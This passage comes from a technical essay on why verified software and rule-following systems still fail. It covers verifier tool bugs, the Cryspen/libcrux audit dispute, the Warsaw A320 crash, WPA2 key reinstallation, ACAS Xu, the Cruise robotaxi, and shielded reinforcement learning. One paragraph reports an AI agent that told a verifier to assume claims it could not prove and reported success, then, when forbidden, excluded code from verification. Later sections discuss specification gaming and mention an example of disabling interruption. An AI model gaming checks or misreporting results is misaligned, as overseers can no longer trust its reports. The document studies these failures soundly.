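The most alarming tool error in these audits resulted from a combination of two mistakes. IronFleet's package included a 64-bit version of the prover, Z3, with 32-bit libraries, so the prover could not start. NuBuild, the program that managed the verification, read the first line of the verifier's output, which listed no errors, and stopped before the line with the message that the prover had died. It then reported success and built the software. In this state, NuBuild accepted any program, including one that asserted that false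 is true.

A third bug had a similar effect. If a user interrupted the verification on Linux or macOS, the verifier reported that it had found no errors.

None of these bugs was in the part of the tool that does the logical reasoning. An auditor can guard against such failures with little effort by running the verifier on an obviously false claim, in the same environment as the real verification, and checking that the verifier rejects it.

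The reasoning parts have errors too, but these seem to matter less in practice. Monniaux and Boulmé quote an estimate that the proof assistant Coq, which CompCert uses, has had about one critical bug a year. They consider it very unlikely that someone would accidentally prove a false theorem about a compiler because of such a bug and not notice. They also found no bugs caused by the tool that translates CompCert's Coq code into an executable program, and suggest that academic efforts to do without this tool may not meet the most pressing needs.

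A tool that translates programs into a proof language deserves more suspicion than one that works in the opposite direction. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) analyses hax, which translates Rust programs into the proof language F*, and identifies three classes of gap between the original program and the translation. Because of these gaps, a proof about the translation may not apply to the program that people run.

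### Code outside the proof

Most known bugs in CompCert were in its last, unverified stage, which expands shorthand instructions and prints the result as text. In one version, the printer wrote "and" for the rare instruction "nand", which gives the opposite result. On four types of processor, a faulty routine for copying memory produced wrong code without warning. Monniaux and Boulmé recommend ordinary systematic testing, which would probably have caught such errors.

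The other error the fuzzers found in lean-zip was of the same type. The proofs in lean-zip cover compression and decompression, but no theorems cover the module that reads ZIP archive headers. When the header of a tiny file gives a data size of several exabytes, this module tries to reserve that much memory and crashes.

Even code with a proof may not have been checked. One function in aws-c-common tests whether a stretch of memory contains only zeros. Amazon's verifier never examined it because the library substituted another version during verification. The real function breaks a C rule about memory access and can give the wrong answer. Priya and colleagues say they found no new bugs in the library. That is hard to reconcile with this bug, though they didn't know whether it had any effect in production.

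*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), the largest recent audit of this kind, led to a public dispute. It reports thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two Rust cryptographic libraries written by the company Cryspen and used by the messaging service Signal. Nine were in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. One of the nine was in hpke-rs, which numbers its encrypted messages with a 32-bit counter. The encryption is secure only if no number is used twice with the same key, but the counter silently returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages. Another was in code that substituted for a processor instruction. The substitute gave different results on different machines and caused decryption failures in Signal. Because verified code relied on it, this flaw is better described as a false assumption.

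Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, published its first findings on 5 February 2026, in *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography*. A week later, Bhargavan (2026), Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that verified software still has bugs, and that over a decade they had repeatedly appeared in unverified parts such as wrappers and platform-specific code. The older library HACL* had needed two corrections to its specifications in nine years. Libcrux was young and only partly verified. Bhargavan acknowledged two of the bugs in libcrux, did not mention hpke-rs, and wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code".

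Symbolic Software then looked for some. Its post *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code*, which uses the name "CE Labs" for Cryspen, describes three errors in the proofs for ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on keys. Two are in the specification. One of these concerns decompression, which turns a short number y of d bits back into a larger one:

Decompress(y) = round(3329 · y / 2ᵈ)

To round a division by N to the nearest whole number, a program adds N/2 before dividing and then drops the remainder. In decompression N is 2ᵈ, so the specification should add 2ᵈ⁻¹. It added 1664 instead, which is right for compression, where N is 3329. For d = 1, decompressing 0 should give 0, but the specification gave 832. Symbolic Software writes that the specification is wrong on every input for all five values of d that it lists. The specification is wrong, but this claim overstates the error, because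 for d = 11 the two formulas agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 inputs, including 0.

The other specification error is a missing conversion, which makes one step of the encryption add quantities in two incompatible representations. The program that people run performs both steps correctly.

The third error is a lemma (an auxiliary claim in a proof) saying that certain 12-bit numbers always fit into a single bit. Somebody had evidently copied it from a similar function without changing the number. A verifier should reject this lemma, but none had checked it. By default, the build system accepted the proofs of slow modules without checking them, and Symbolic Software found no automated run that changed this setting. The project's status page nevertheless listed the module as fully verified. The modules that would have compared the program with the two faulty specifications were also exempt from checking.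 Checking them should have produced a failure, because the program was correct and didn't match the specifications.

Bhargavan's claim holds up in the sense that nobody had shown that the verified modules compute a wrong result. Symbolic Software's own tests of ML-KEM support this. A later version of libcrux passed all 54 tests that could be run on it, while 24 did not apply (Symbolic Software, 2026). But a customer who relied on the word "verified" had less assurance than the status page indicated. Bhargavan also writes that every change must pass verification again before Cryspen accepts it. This is consistent with the auditors' findings only if "pass verification" includes modules whose proofs nobody checks.

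Neither side is neutral, because Bhargavan wrote the faulty specification and Symbolic Software has since released a library that competes with hpke-rs. But the important facts do not depend on either side's word, since anyone can recalculate the rounding error. In its own security advisory of 12 February, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26* (2026), Cryspen lists several fixes and credits Kobeissi with first reporting two of the problems. Kobeissi also compared Cryspen's software with Amazon's verified cryptography and found the same types of failure there, but Amazon documented more clearly what its proofs covered and ran them automatically.

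AI agents can create unchecked code on purpose. In Philipp's project, an agent that couldn't prove some claims about ML-KEM told the verifier to assume them and reported success. Philipp caught this in review and forbade it in the agent's instructions. The agent later excluded code from verification in many places instead. A complete ban on exclusions wasn't practical, because some code, such as networking code, has to stay outside the proof. Counting assumptions and exclusions is therefore a sensible early step in any audit of agent-verified software.

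### The verified parts held up well

Over more than eight months of work, Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for protocol errors in the three verified systems and found none. They counted 12 protocol bugs in one year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals directly, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. Even so, these findings are good evidence that the proofs worked. Monniaux and Boulmé likewise report no errors in the verified parts of CompCert, and the fuzzers found no memory errors in lean-zip's verified code.

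Fonseca and colleagues explain convincingly that a verified component misbehaves only if the program contains an error and the specification or the verifier contains another that hides it. IronFleet's specification was too weak to rule out duplicates, but its program removed them anyway. The ML-KEM specification rounded wrongly, but the program rounded correctly. The need for two matching errors protects well against slips, which are unlikely to match by chance, but poorly against hazards the author doesn't know about, because the author will leave them out of both the specification and the program.

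A project to verify Rust's standard library gave a similar result, though it started with software that had many tests and few proofs. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (Cook, Delmas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon, the Rust Foundation and outside contributors proved the absence of certain memory errors in thousands of the library's functions. They found no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerability, but they did find missing safety warnings, incorrect safety comments and wrong documentation, which are faults in a specification written in English. They also found bugs in functions that use special processor instructions, but through random testing rather than proof.

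Cook and colleagues plausibly credit the library's existing tests for the lack of new vulnerabilities, but the proofs also left much unchecked. Of 33,955 functions, an automatic tool could set up proofs for 16,748, and 11,970 succeeded. The main verifier doesn't check for some kinds of memory error, such as two parts of a program changing the same data at once. It also doesn't check that a list's length stays within its capacity, a rule similar to the one Amazon's engineers got wrong for byte buffers. The successes include 622 functions marked as unsafe in Rust that had no written specification. Any of these may be dangerous in a way that the verifier doesn't check.

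### Three omissions among forty errors

Five of the audits describe or count their findings individually, which makes it possible to sort them:

| Audited software | Omitted or wrong specification | False assumption | Faulty tool | Code never verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet, Verdi, Chapar | 2 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| aws-c-common | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| libcrux, hpke-rs | 3 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| lean-zip | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
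| Ada/SPARK collection | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 14 | 3 | 11 |

The false lemma about 12-bit numbers appears under "code never verified", because the tool would have rejected it if anyone had run the check.

Strictly defined, an omission is a requirement missing from the specification of something that has been proved. Only three of the 40 errors qualify: IronFleet's duplicates, FrodoKEM's bits and the swapped SSH fields. IronFleet's developers would dispute the first. In the other nine specification errors, somebody tried to state the requirement and got it wrong. In a broader sense, any error in code without a specification is also an omission, since no formula forbids it.

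The three requirements missing from the specifications already existed elsewhere. IronFleet's program removed duplicates, and the standards for FrodoKEM and SSH state the correct rules. None of the audits found a hazard that the specification, the program and the relevant standard all omitted.

This doesn't show that such hazards are rare. Bug studies count only the bugs that somebody found, and Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate how many they missed. Priya and colleagues write of their specifications that "we do not know what bugs remain". The methods also favour certain kinds of error. Fuzzing mostly finds crashes and memory errors, so 105 million runs of lean-zip provide little evidence about whether its theorems leave out something that users need. One of its main theorems states that unpacking a compressed file gives back the original, which by itself would also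 be true of a program that never compressed anything. Negative testing works only where there is code to disable, vacuity detection only where somebody has written a check, and test examples only where a standard covers the case.

The proportions in the table therefore depend heavily on where the auditors looked. Fonseca and colleagues concentrated on the source code and specifications of three prototypes, and say they may have under-counted errors elsewhere in the trusted computing base. The count for libcrux and hpke-rs also depends on which projects are included, since Symbolic Software's *CE Labs’ Approach to TLS* (2026) adds five bugs in related software. None of these methods would detect a hazard that nobody had thought of, because it would leave no discrepancy to find. Such a hazard is more likely to emerge from an accident or an attack, as happened with the Wi-Fi security protocol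 WPA2, which had a published proof.

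## Case reports of systems that met their stated rules and still failed

Accidents and attacks sometimes expose a hazard that every earlier check missed. Public reports let us compare the rule with what happened in four cases: a runway accident, an attack on Wi-Fi, a calculation about a prototype system for keeping aircraft apart, and a robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian. None of the rules was originally written in temporal logic, so the formulas below are translations.

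For each case, one can also name an audit method that might have found the hazard in time. These choices all rely on hindsight, because anyone who knows how an accident happened also knows which question to ask.

### An A320 that landed on one leg

Lufthansa flight 2904 ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw in heavy rain on 14 September 1993. Two of the 70 people on board died. The Airbus A320 slows down after landing with wheel brakes, ground spoilers (wing panels that reduce lift) and thrust reversers, which direct the engine exhaust forwards. Deploying the spoilers or reversers in flight could cause a crash, so the software blocks them until sensors indicate that the aircraft is on the ground.

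The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the conditions in English. They amount to:

G(reversers → (left ∧ right))

G(spoilers → ((left ∧ right) ∨ fast))

Here "left" means that at least 6,300 kg is pressing on the left main landing-gear leg, enough to compress its shock absorber, and "right" means the same for the right leg. "Fast" means that the wheels on both legs are spinning faster than the equivalent of 72 knots (133 km/h). The textbook by Atlee and colleagues ties reverse thrust to pulses from the wheels, but according to the Main Commission, wheel speed could release only the spoilers, and the reversers needed weight on both legs.

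Pilots who landed earlier had warned of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so the crew flew faster than usual, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. By touchdown, the wind had become a tailwind of about 18 knots, above the limit of 10. The pilot banked right to counter the crosswind, and the right landing gear touched the runway first.

| Seconds after first contact | Event | Distance from start of runway |
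|---|---|---|
| 0 | Right main leg on the ground | 770 m |
| 3 | Nose leg on the ground | 1,028 m |
| 4 | Crew selects full reverse thrust | 1,113 m |
| 9 | Left main leg on the ground | 1,525 m |
| 11 | Spoilers fully extended | 1,680 m |
| 14 | Reversers at full power | 1,900 m |
| 31 | Aircraft leaves the runway at 72 knots | 2,800 m |
| 34 | Aircraft hits an embankment | 2,890 m |

The aircraft had already passed more than half of the runway when the software released the spoilers and reversers. The wheel brakes started later still, about four seconds after the left leg touched down. The commission's report is inconsistent about the cause of this delay. Its narrative ties the brakes to the 72-knot condition, but its technical description excludes that condition and gives a different one, based on a reference speed that the brake computer calculates.

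The aircraft was moving so fast that its wings still carried most of its weight. Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, estimates that at 149 knots, the speed when the nose leg touched down, the wings carried 49.5 tonnes and the wheels only 9.3. Compressing both main legs takes 12.6 tonnes, so even a level landing would have delayed braking by about four seconds. Spoilers would have shifted weight onto the wheels, but the software would not extend them until the wheels already carried enough weight. The alternative condition, wheel spin-up, was not met either, because the tyres were sliding on a film of water.

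The rule achieved its purpose, since neither device deployed in flight. It relied on the domain assumption that an aircraft in the air never has weight on both main legs, which held throughout in Warsaw. But passengers also need the aircraft to brake once it has landed, and this depends on the converse assumption, that an aircraft on the ground has weight on both legs or fast-spinning wheels. The hazard arose because this second assumption was false for nine seconds.

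The crew's manual did not clearly distinguish landing from detecting a landing. In the passages quoted in *Analysis of a Technical Description of the Airbus A320 Braking System* (Ladkin, 1995), the spoilers extend "At MLG touch down" (MLG is the main landing gear), with no explanation of how the aircraft detects a touchdown. The commission concluded that the crew wrongly believed both main landing gear legs were on the runway.

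In *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, Ladkin rewrites the manual's description as diagrams that translate into temporal logic. As a precaution, Ladkin suggests listing every variable and, for each one that represents a fact about the environment, adding a second variable for the sensed value. The list for the A320 brakes has 30 variables, eight of which represent such facts. Once "touchdown" and "sensed touchdown" are separate entries, an auditor can ask when they might differ.

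With hindsight, van Lamsweerde's method of negating each assumption looks like the best fit. It would lead an auditor to ask how an aircraft could be on the ground without enough weight on both legs. The aircraft could land on one leg in a crosswind, or land too fast. Both are foreseeable, and Lufthansa's manual allowed up to 20 knots of extra speed in windshear. Leyman calculates that the logic worked up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed, which left a margin of 3 knots in winds that might reach 30. Leyman considers that margin insufficient. Airbus's manual allowed only 15 extra knots, for a margin of 8. An auditor who compared the assumption with the airline's manual could have found this problem before the accident.

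The rule's contribution to the deaths is less clear. The commission named the crew's decisions as the cause and added that design features had limited the crew's ability to brake. Leyman, who had earlier connections with Airbus, calculated the stopping distance under a rule like that of the A330 and A340, which requires only one main leg and the nose leg to be on the ground. Leyman's text gives 2,510 metres, but the table shows that this figure also assumes no sliding on water. With only the rule changed, the distance is 2,745 metres. The aircraft would still have stopped on the runway, but with 55 metres to spare, a thin margin for a model with several guessed parameters. Landing within Lufthansa's limits for speed and tailwind would also have prevented the accident, by a much larger margin.

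The crew had no emergency override, and the commission recommended that Airbus look into one. An override would help on a wet runway, but it would also let a pilot deploy the reversers in flight, which the rule was meant to prevent. Leyman had heard informally of another fix, in which Airbus changed the logic to remove part of the lift at touchdown.

Nineteen years later, a Tupolev Tu-204 landed so softly in a crosswind in Moscow that its weight sensors did not register the landing. Leveson recounts that the pilots expected the reversers to deploy as usual and quickly increased engine power. The reversers had not deployed, so the engines pushed the aircraft forwards, and it eventually hit a highway embankment. Here the same kind of failed assumption not only delayed braking but also made the aircraft accelerate when the pilots tried to brake.

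### WPA2: a secret key is not enough

In Warsaw, a rule depended on a false assumption about the physical world. In the Wi-Fi security protocol WPA2, one proof assumed a property that another part of the protocol was supposed to provide, but nobody had proved that it did.

A device joining a protected Wi-Fi network exchanges four messages with the access point. This *four-way handshake* confirms that both sides know a shared secret and creates a fresh key for encrypting traffic. Vanhoef (2017) writes in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* that in over a decade, nobody had found an attack on the handshake other than guessing the password. Researchers had also proved that the new key remains secret and that the encryption protocol is secure. Vanhoef dated the handshake proof to 2005 in a talk to the Wi-Fi Alliance, the industry's trade association.

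The secrecy proof covers every run that an attacker can bring about within the limits of the mathematical model. In temporal logic, it amounts to:

G ¬attacker_has_key

This formula was meant to stop outsiders from reading or forging traffic. It is necessary, since an attacker with the key could decrypt everything, but a secret key protects traffic only if the devices use it properly. The encryption combines the key with a number called a *nonce*, which must not repeat while the key stays the same. Devices avoid repeats by counting upwards, but installing a key resets the count.

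The 2017 attack made a device reinstall a key it was already using. This reset the nonce counter, so nonces repeated and the encryption no longer protected the data, although the attacker had not learned the negotiated key. Researchers had proved that the handshake kept the key secret and authenticated both sides, and both properties still held during the attack.

The missing requirement is that a device installs each key at most once. For every key k:

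G(install_k → X G ¬install_k)

Verification missed the hazard because no formula in the handshake's specification forbade it. A model that records only who knows which key could not even express the requirement, because it would have no label for installing a key. For the encryption, the same gap was a failed domain assumption, since proofs about this kind of encryption assume that nonces do not repeat. Both proofs were therefore correct, but nobody had proved that the handshake satisfied the encryption's assumption. The message counter in hpke-rs broke the same requirement in a different way, by silently returning to zero.

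In hindsight, an auditor could have listed the assumptions of the encryption proof and looked for a proved guarantee that matched each one. The assumption that nonces never repeat under one key would have had no match. This check requires reading both proofs together, but it does not require thinking of the attack. The STPA question of when a command is hazardous might also have worked, if the analyst had treated "install the key" as a command and "key already in use" as a context. A consistency check would have found nothing, because the secrecy requirement does not contradict itself or the missing requirement.

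Later formal models of WPA2 let the attacker exploit repeated nonces. In such a model, the attack succeeds without countermeasures, and with suitable ones the keys can be proved to remain secret. But the modellers already knew which weakness to include. Even after the attack had exposed the missing requirement, its discoverers found variants in 2018 that circumvented their own first countermeasures, and they proposed stronger ones.

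### ACAS Xu: advice that passes one step at a time

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It repeatedly advises the aircraft to carry on or to turn left or right, weakly or strongly. An early prototype stored its advice in a very large table, and researchers trained a set of much smaller neural networks to replace it. These networks became a standard test for programs that verify neural networks.

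Verification usually concerned *input-output properties*, which restrict the advice a network may give for some range of inputs, such as the distance, direction and speed of the other aircraft. One typical property is that the network must not report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. Researchers write these properties as inequalities on the network's inputs and outputs. As a temporal-logic formula, the example amounts to:

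G((close ∧ ahead ∧ approaching) → ¬clear)

Properties like this one are meant to rule out advice that is obviously dangerous. A proof covers infinitely many inputs, so it is much stronger evidence than testing a few thousand encounters. But it concerns a single piece of advice, whereas aircraft collide after a sequence of them. Each turn changes the positions of the two aircraft, and the new positions become the next input. Analysing this whole cycle is called *closed-loop* analysis, and the requirement is that the aircraft always stay at least some distance d apart:

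G(distance ≥ d)

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) applies this kind of analysis to the networks using backreachability, which works backwards from collisions to the situations that could lead to them. To make this feasible, the method quantizes the states, replacing continuous quantities such as distance and angle with a grid. The analysis found encounters that end in collisions even though the aircraft follows the networks' advice.

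A published excerpt from one run illustrates the problem. The other aircraft comes from almost directly behind. From step 60 to step 68 the networks advise a weak right turn, and from step 69 a strong one, while the distance shrinks:

| Step | Advice | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Weak right | 4,208 feet |
| 64 | Weak right | 3,367 feet |
| 68 | Weak right | 2,532 feet |
| 69 | Strong right | 2,306 feet |
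| 71 | Strong right | 1,787 feet |

The other aircraft is never ahead during this stretch, so the example property holds without restricting the advice. No single piece of advice looks absurd. The previous advice helps determine which network is used next, and at least four networks are used during these twelve steps. A proof about one of them therefore covers only part of the encounter.

Here too, the hazard went undetected because no formula forbade it. The labels were sufficient to write one, since distance is one of the networks' inputs. But nobody can prove a lower limit on distance from a network alone, because the next distance also depends on how both aircraft fly. A proof also needs a model of their motion, with its own domain assumptions.

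Preventing collisions is the whole purpose of the system, so any hazard analysis would have listed collision first. Verifiers probably concentrated on input-output properties because their tools could handle a network on its own much more easily than one steering an aircraft. A falsifier like the one Jin and colleagues used on engine models could have searched simulated encounters for collisions long before a closed-loop proof was practical. It would have needed only a requirement that covered the whole encounter.

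The collisions occurred in a mathematical model and involved neural networks that imitate an early prototype of ACAS Xu, so they are not evidence that the finished system is unsafe. But they do show that a controller can satisfy sensible properties at every step and still fail at its main task.

### A robotaxi that pulled over with a person underneath

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

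*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) explains that the second movement was a safety measure. It was meant to bring the car to a *minimal risk condition*, a state in which a vehicle that can't continue its journey endangers people as little as possible. Leaving the flow of traffic after a crash is normally sensible, because other vehicles could hit a car that blocks a lane.

Cruise's software did not pull over after every collision. According to Fortune (2024), it did so here because it had misclassified the crash as a side impact. Public accounts describe the rule only in English, and only in part, but it amounts roughly to:

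G(side_impact → F roadside)

The robotaxi had begun to follow this rule when it dragged the pedestrian. Exponent, an engineering consultancy that investigated the crash, found that the robotaxi failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and got its own location wrong. Together, these errors led it to drive on instead of making an emergency stop (Carrier Management, 2024). *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) adds that the software lost track of the pedestrian after the first car hit her, and did not detect her during the dragging even though her legs were partly in view of one of the robotaxi's cameras.

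The immediate cause was again a failed domain assumption, that "side impact" is true only when the car has been in a side impact. If the software had classified the crash correctly, the car would apparently have stayed where it was. But a more accurate classifier would not remove the whole hazard, because a person can also end up under the car after a real side impact, for example a cyclist who falls beneath it, and the rule would then make the car move. To prevent that, the specification needs a label for a person under or touching the car, or a rule that is safe without such a label.

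*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* suggests a rule of the second kind: after a crash with a pedestrian, the car should wait for remote confirmation before it moves. A stricter version for all collisions is:

G(halted → ((still U confirmed) ∨ G still))

"Halted" means that the car has just come to a stop after a collision, "still" means that it is not moving, and "confirmed" means that a person has checked that it may move. This version works regardless of which part of the car was hit or where the pedestrian is, but the car must detect that it has crashed, as the Cruise robotaxi did.

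The rule would leave more cars stopped in traffic, and it works only if the remote staff can see what the car's software missed. They probably could have in this case, since *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* reports that the remote assistance contractors seemed to know about the dragging almost immediately. Cruise's own crisis team did not realize it had happened until early the next morning.

In hindsight, STPA seems well suited to this hazard, with "pull over" as the command and "a person is under the car" as the context. Before the accident, though, analysts would have found the hazard only if someone had included the space under the car among the variables.

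Five weeks after the crash, Cruise described the fault in a safety recall covering 950 vehicles. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, quotes Cruise as saying that the software could make a car pull over "instead of remaining stationary when a pullover is not the desired post-collision response". Cruise gave a pedestrian lying low in the car's path as one such situation. This wording comes close to stating the missing requirement.

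The public account of the crash relies heavily on investigations that Cruise commissioned. Cruise hired Exponent for the technical analysis and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but not those of General Motors. These are reasons for caution about the report's account of who knew what. They matter less for the finding that the car moved with a person underneath, because that finding was against Cruise's interest and Cruise's own recall supports it.

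### Causes without rates

Case reports can establish that an omission or a false assumption leads to harm, and they can often show how. With the Warsaw flight recorder data, we can follow the landing second by second and see which condition was still unmet. A bug study can identify the same kind of gap, but it usually can't show whether the gap would ever harm anyone. Only the two accidents provide evidence of actual harm, however, because the researchers who discovered the WPA2 flaw demonstrated an attack, and the ACAS Xu collisions occurred in a model.

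A case report alone is not enough to determine how much of the harm to attribute to the rule. For Warsaw, the answer depends on which other facts are held fixed, and any of several changes would have kept the aircraft on the runway. These reports also cannot establish that an audit would have prevented anything. Testing that would require auditors who see the original specification but not the accident report.

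Case reports also cannot show how often specifications fail in this way. The Warsaw aircraft had completed 6,721 flights, but one accident in 6,721 is not a usable failure rate, since investigators examined this aircraft only because it had crashed. A proper estimate would require the number of landings by all A320s and the number in which the software delayed braking. A delay of a few seconds on a long, dry runway would not normally lead to an accident report.

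Some harmful events also come close to leaving no accurate public record. Fortune reports that Cruise initially told some regulators that its car had stopped after hitting the woman, but did not mention the dragging. Cruise later acknowledged that the California Department of Motor Vehicles had suspended its driverless permits partly because of this omission. If the first version had stood, the record would have described a robotaxi that stopped after hitting a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, and no one would have had reason from that account to question the rule about pulling over.

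## Experiments with agents trained on temporal-logic specifications

The A320 and the robotaxi ran into gaps in their rules by accident. Training can lead an agent into such a gap because it is a search for behaviour that earns more reward. In *reinforcement learning*, a program called an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually adopts a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, that earns more reward. Each attempt at the task is an *episode*. If the most rewarding behaviour lies in a gap that the authors overlooked, the agent may learn that behaviour. Researchers call this *specification gaming*.

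### From a formula to a reward

A formula can enter training by determining the reward or by restricting the agent's actions. For a reward, software first translates the formula into an *automaton*, a small machine that reads the labels of each state and remembers what matters for the formula. Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints*, use the example of a robot that must walk between an office and a coffee room forever:

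GF(office ∧ XF coffee)

A reward that depends only on the robot's position can't describe this task, because the right move in the corridor depends on which room the robot visited last. The automaton records the room, and the agent learns what to do for each combination of position and automaton state. For a task that ends, the simplest scheme gives a reward of 1 if the automaton accepts the finished run and 0 otherwise. Under this scheme, an agent may try for a long time before it gets any reward. Voloshin and colleagues found that a method of this kind learned poorly but did better with *shaping*, which adds rewards for partial progress.

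Translating a formula into rewards can introduce a mismatch between the two. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives a counterexample showing that, under an earlier method of computing rewards from an automaton, the policy with the highest reward can fail to satisfy the formula even though another policy would.

Wrong labels also cause problems. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) points out that methods for learning such automata assume perfect labels, which robot sensors seldom provide. In *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022), an agent digs for gold and can't be sure whether it has found any. Digging the same square again should not make it more confident, but its confidence rises each time if the method treats every dig as independent evidence. A reward that depended on that confidence would encourage the agent to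 keep digging an empty square.

### How a shield decides what to block

Engineers build a shield from the formula to restrict the agent's actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) explains the construction with a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres. Each second, up to 1 litre flows out, and 1 to 2 litres flow in if a valve is open. The agent operates the valve and tries to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep its position for three seconds after each change, to limit wear.

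1. Software translates these rules into an automaton with an error state, which a run enters when it breaks a rule.
2. The designers describe in a second automaton how the water level can change. This abstract model contains the limits on the flow but leaves out the energy use, which the agent has to learn.
3. Software combines the two automata into a game. In each round the environment makes any observation that the model allows, and then the agent acts. The agent loses if the rules reach their error state. For the tank, the game has 602 states.
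4. Software computes the *winning region*, the states from which the agent can avoid losing forever, whatever the environment does. It can start with all states that are not yet lost and keep removing those from which the environment can force the game out of the remaining set.
5. In each state, the shield allows exactly those actions that keep the game in the winning region.

The resulting shield doesn't let the agent open the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because the valve must then stay open for three seconds and could let in 6 litres. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, since three seconds with the valve closed could drain 3 litres.

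Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on grid worlds, a simulated car, the Atari game Seaquest and the water tank. The shielded agents followed the rules throughout training and performed at least as well as the unshielded ones. In one variant, the shield replaces an unsafe action after the agent has chosen it. Because the agent never experiences the consequences of the unsafe action, it may still choose unsafe actions after training, so the shield has to stay on.

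### Dangers that a shield allows

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields interfere as little as possible. A shield blocks an action only if the action could lead to a violation of the formula in some environment that fits the model. This helps the agent earn reward, but it also means the shield never blocks an action because of a danger the formula leaves out.

The rule for the allowed actions makes this precise. If g is the current state of the game, l the observed labels, δ the function that gives the next state and W the winning region, then

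allowed(g, l) = {a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}

Earlier labels and actions determine g, so the world affects which actions are allowed only through labels. If the train is above the river and the labels and actions so far match those before a platform stop, g and l are the same in both places. A shield built from the door rule therefore allows the same actions above the river as at the platform, including opening the doors.

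An event missing from the model has a more drastic effect. When the environment does something that the model rules out, the game counts as won, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model. Alshiekh and colleagues call the resulting state a "paradise state". Every action keeps the game won, so the shield no longer blocks anything. Suppose the water pressure rises and 3 litres flow into the tank each second. The shield still lets the agent open the valve at 93 litres, even though three seconds of inflow can now overfill the tank. Once the shield observes a level that the model excludes, it allows every action.

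Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their method is that it needs a model. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduces this need by learning the relevant probabilities from experience. The formula then holds with at least the required probability, at a stated confidence level, but people still have to write the formula. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates the model from a simulator, so the user doesn't have to write or inspect it. That saves work, but it removes a point at which somebody might notice that the simulator contains no bridges. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) warns that a shielded agent may violate its specification if the model is wrong about which states can follow which.

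A more cautious design treats whatever the agent can't observe as dangerous. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) applies this design to a robot that discovers obstacles as it moves. The method keeps the robot inside the area it can currently see, and switches to a new shield once one exists for the robot's present position. The robot never hit an obstacle in the experiments. However, the designers must list in advance every safety objective that could arise, so the method handles obstacles in unexpected places but not new kinds of hazard.

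### Satisfying a clause without using it

An agent can also satisfy a specification without ever doing what one of its clauses describes. Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, studies this with FrozenLake, a standard grid game in which an agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. Bacchiani adds an optional square, "act", which creates an obligation to visit another square, "reset":

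F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G(act → F reset)

Two routes reach the goal in eight moves. One crosses "act" and later "reset", while the other avoids "act". Both satisfy the formula and earn the same reward, but only the first uses the reset clause.

To tell them apart automatically, Bacchiani applies vacuity detection to the runs of a learned policy. Replacing "reset" with false turns the last clause into G ¬act. The route that avoids "act" still satisfies the altered formula, so it never needed the reset, whereas the other route fails. The *conditional vacuity* of a policy is

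V = 1 − Pr(the run needs the reset | the run satisfies the formula)

V is 0 if every successful run needed the reset and 1 if none did. It is undefined if the policy never succeeds.

A high V may come from the environment rather than from training, because there may be no other way to succeed. Bacchiani therefore computes an *environmental floor*, the lowest V that any policy can have while satisfying the formula with at least a chosen probability. In FrozenLake the floor is 0, so the map doesn't force any agent to avoid "act". A further measure, the *excess*, compares a policy's V with the average V of other learned policies that do about equally well on the formula and the task.

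Bacchiani trained agents with three rewards: the game's own reward, a reward of the all-or-nothing kind for satisfying the formula, and that reward plus shaping. The results fall into six regimes, which a report of success rates alone would not distinguish:

| Regime | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Matched excess | Equally successful policies use the clause to different degrees, depending on the reward | FrozenLake |
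| Invariance | The clause plays the same role under every reward | A taxi whose learned policies all avoid the square that triggers a maintenance visit |
| Attenuation | Policies differ, but the choice of reward does not explain it | An office robot that may fetch coffee or mail first |
| Trade-off | The task reward and the formula favour different policies | A button that disables interruption |
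| Learnability or stability split | Some rewards do not reliably lead to a satisfying policy | A grid whose colours the agent must visit in order |
| Ablation hazard | Removing the clause and retraining is not a valid test | Many published specifications |

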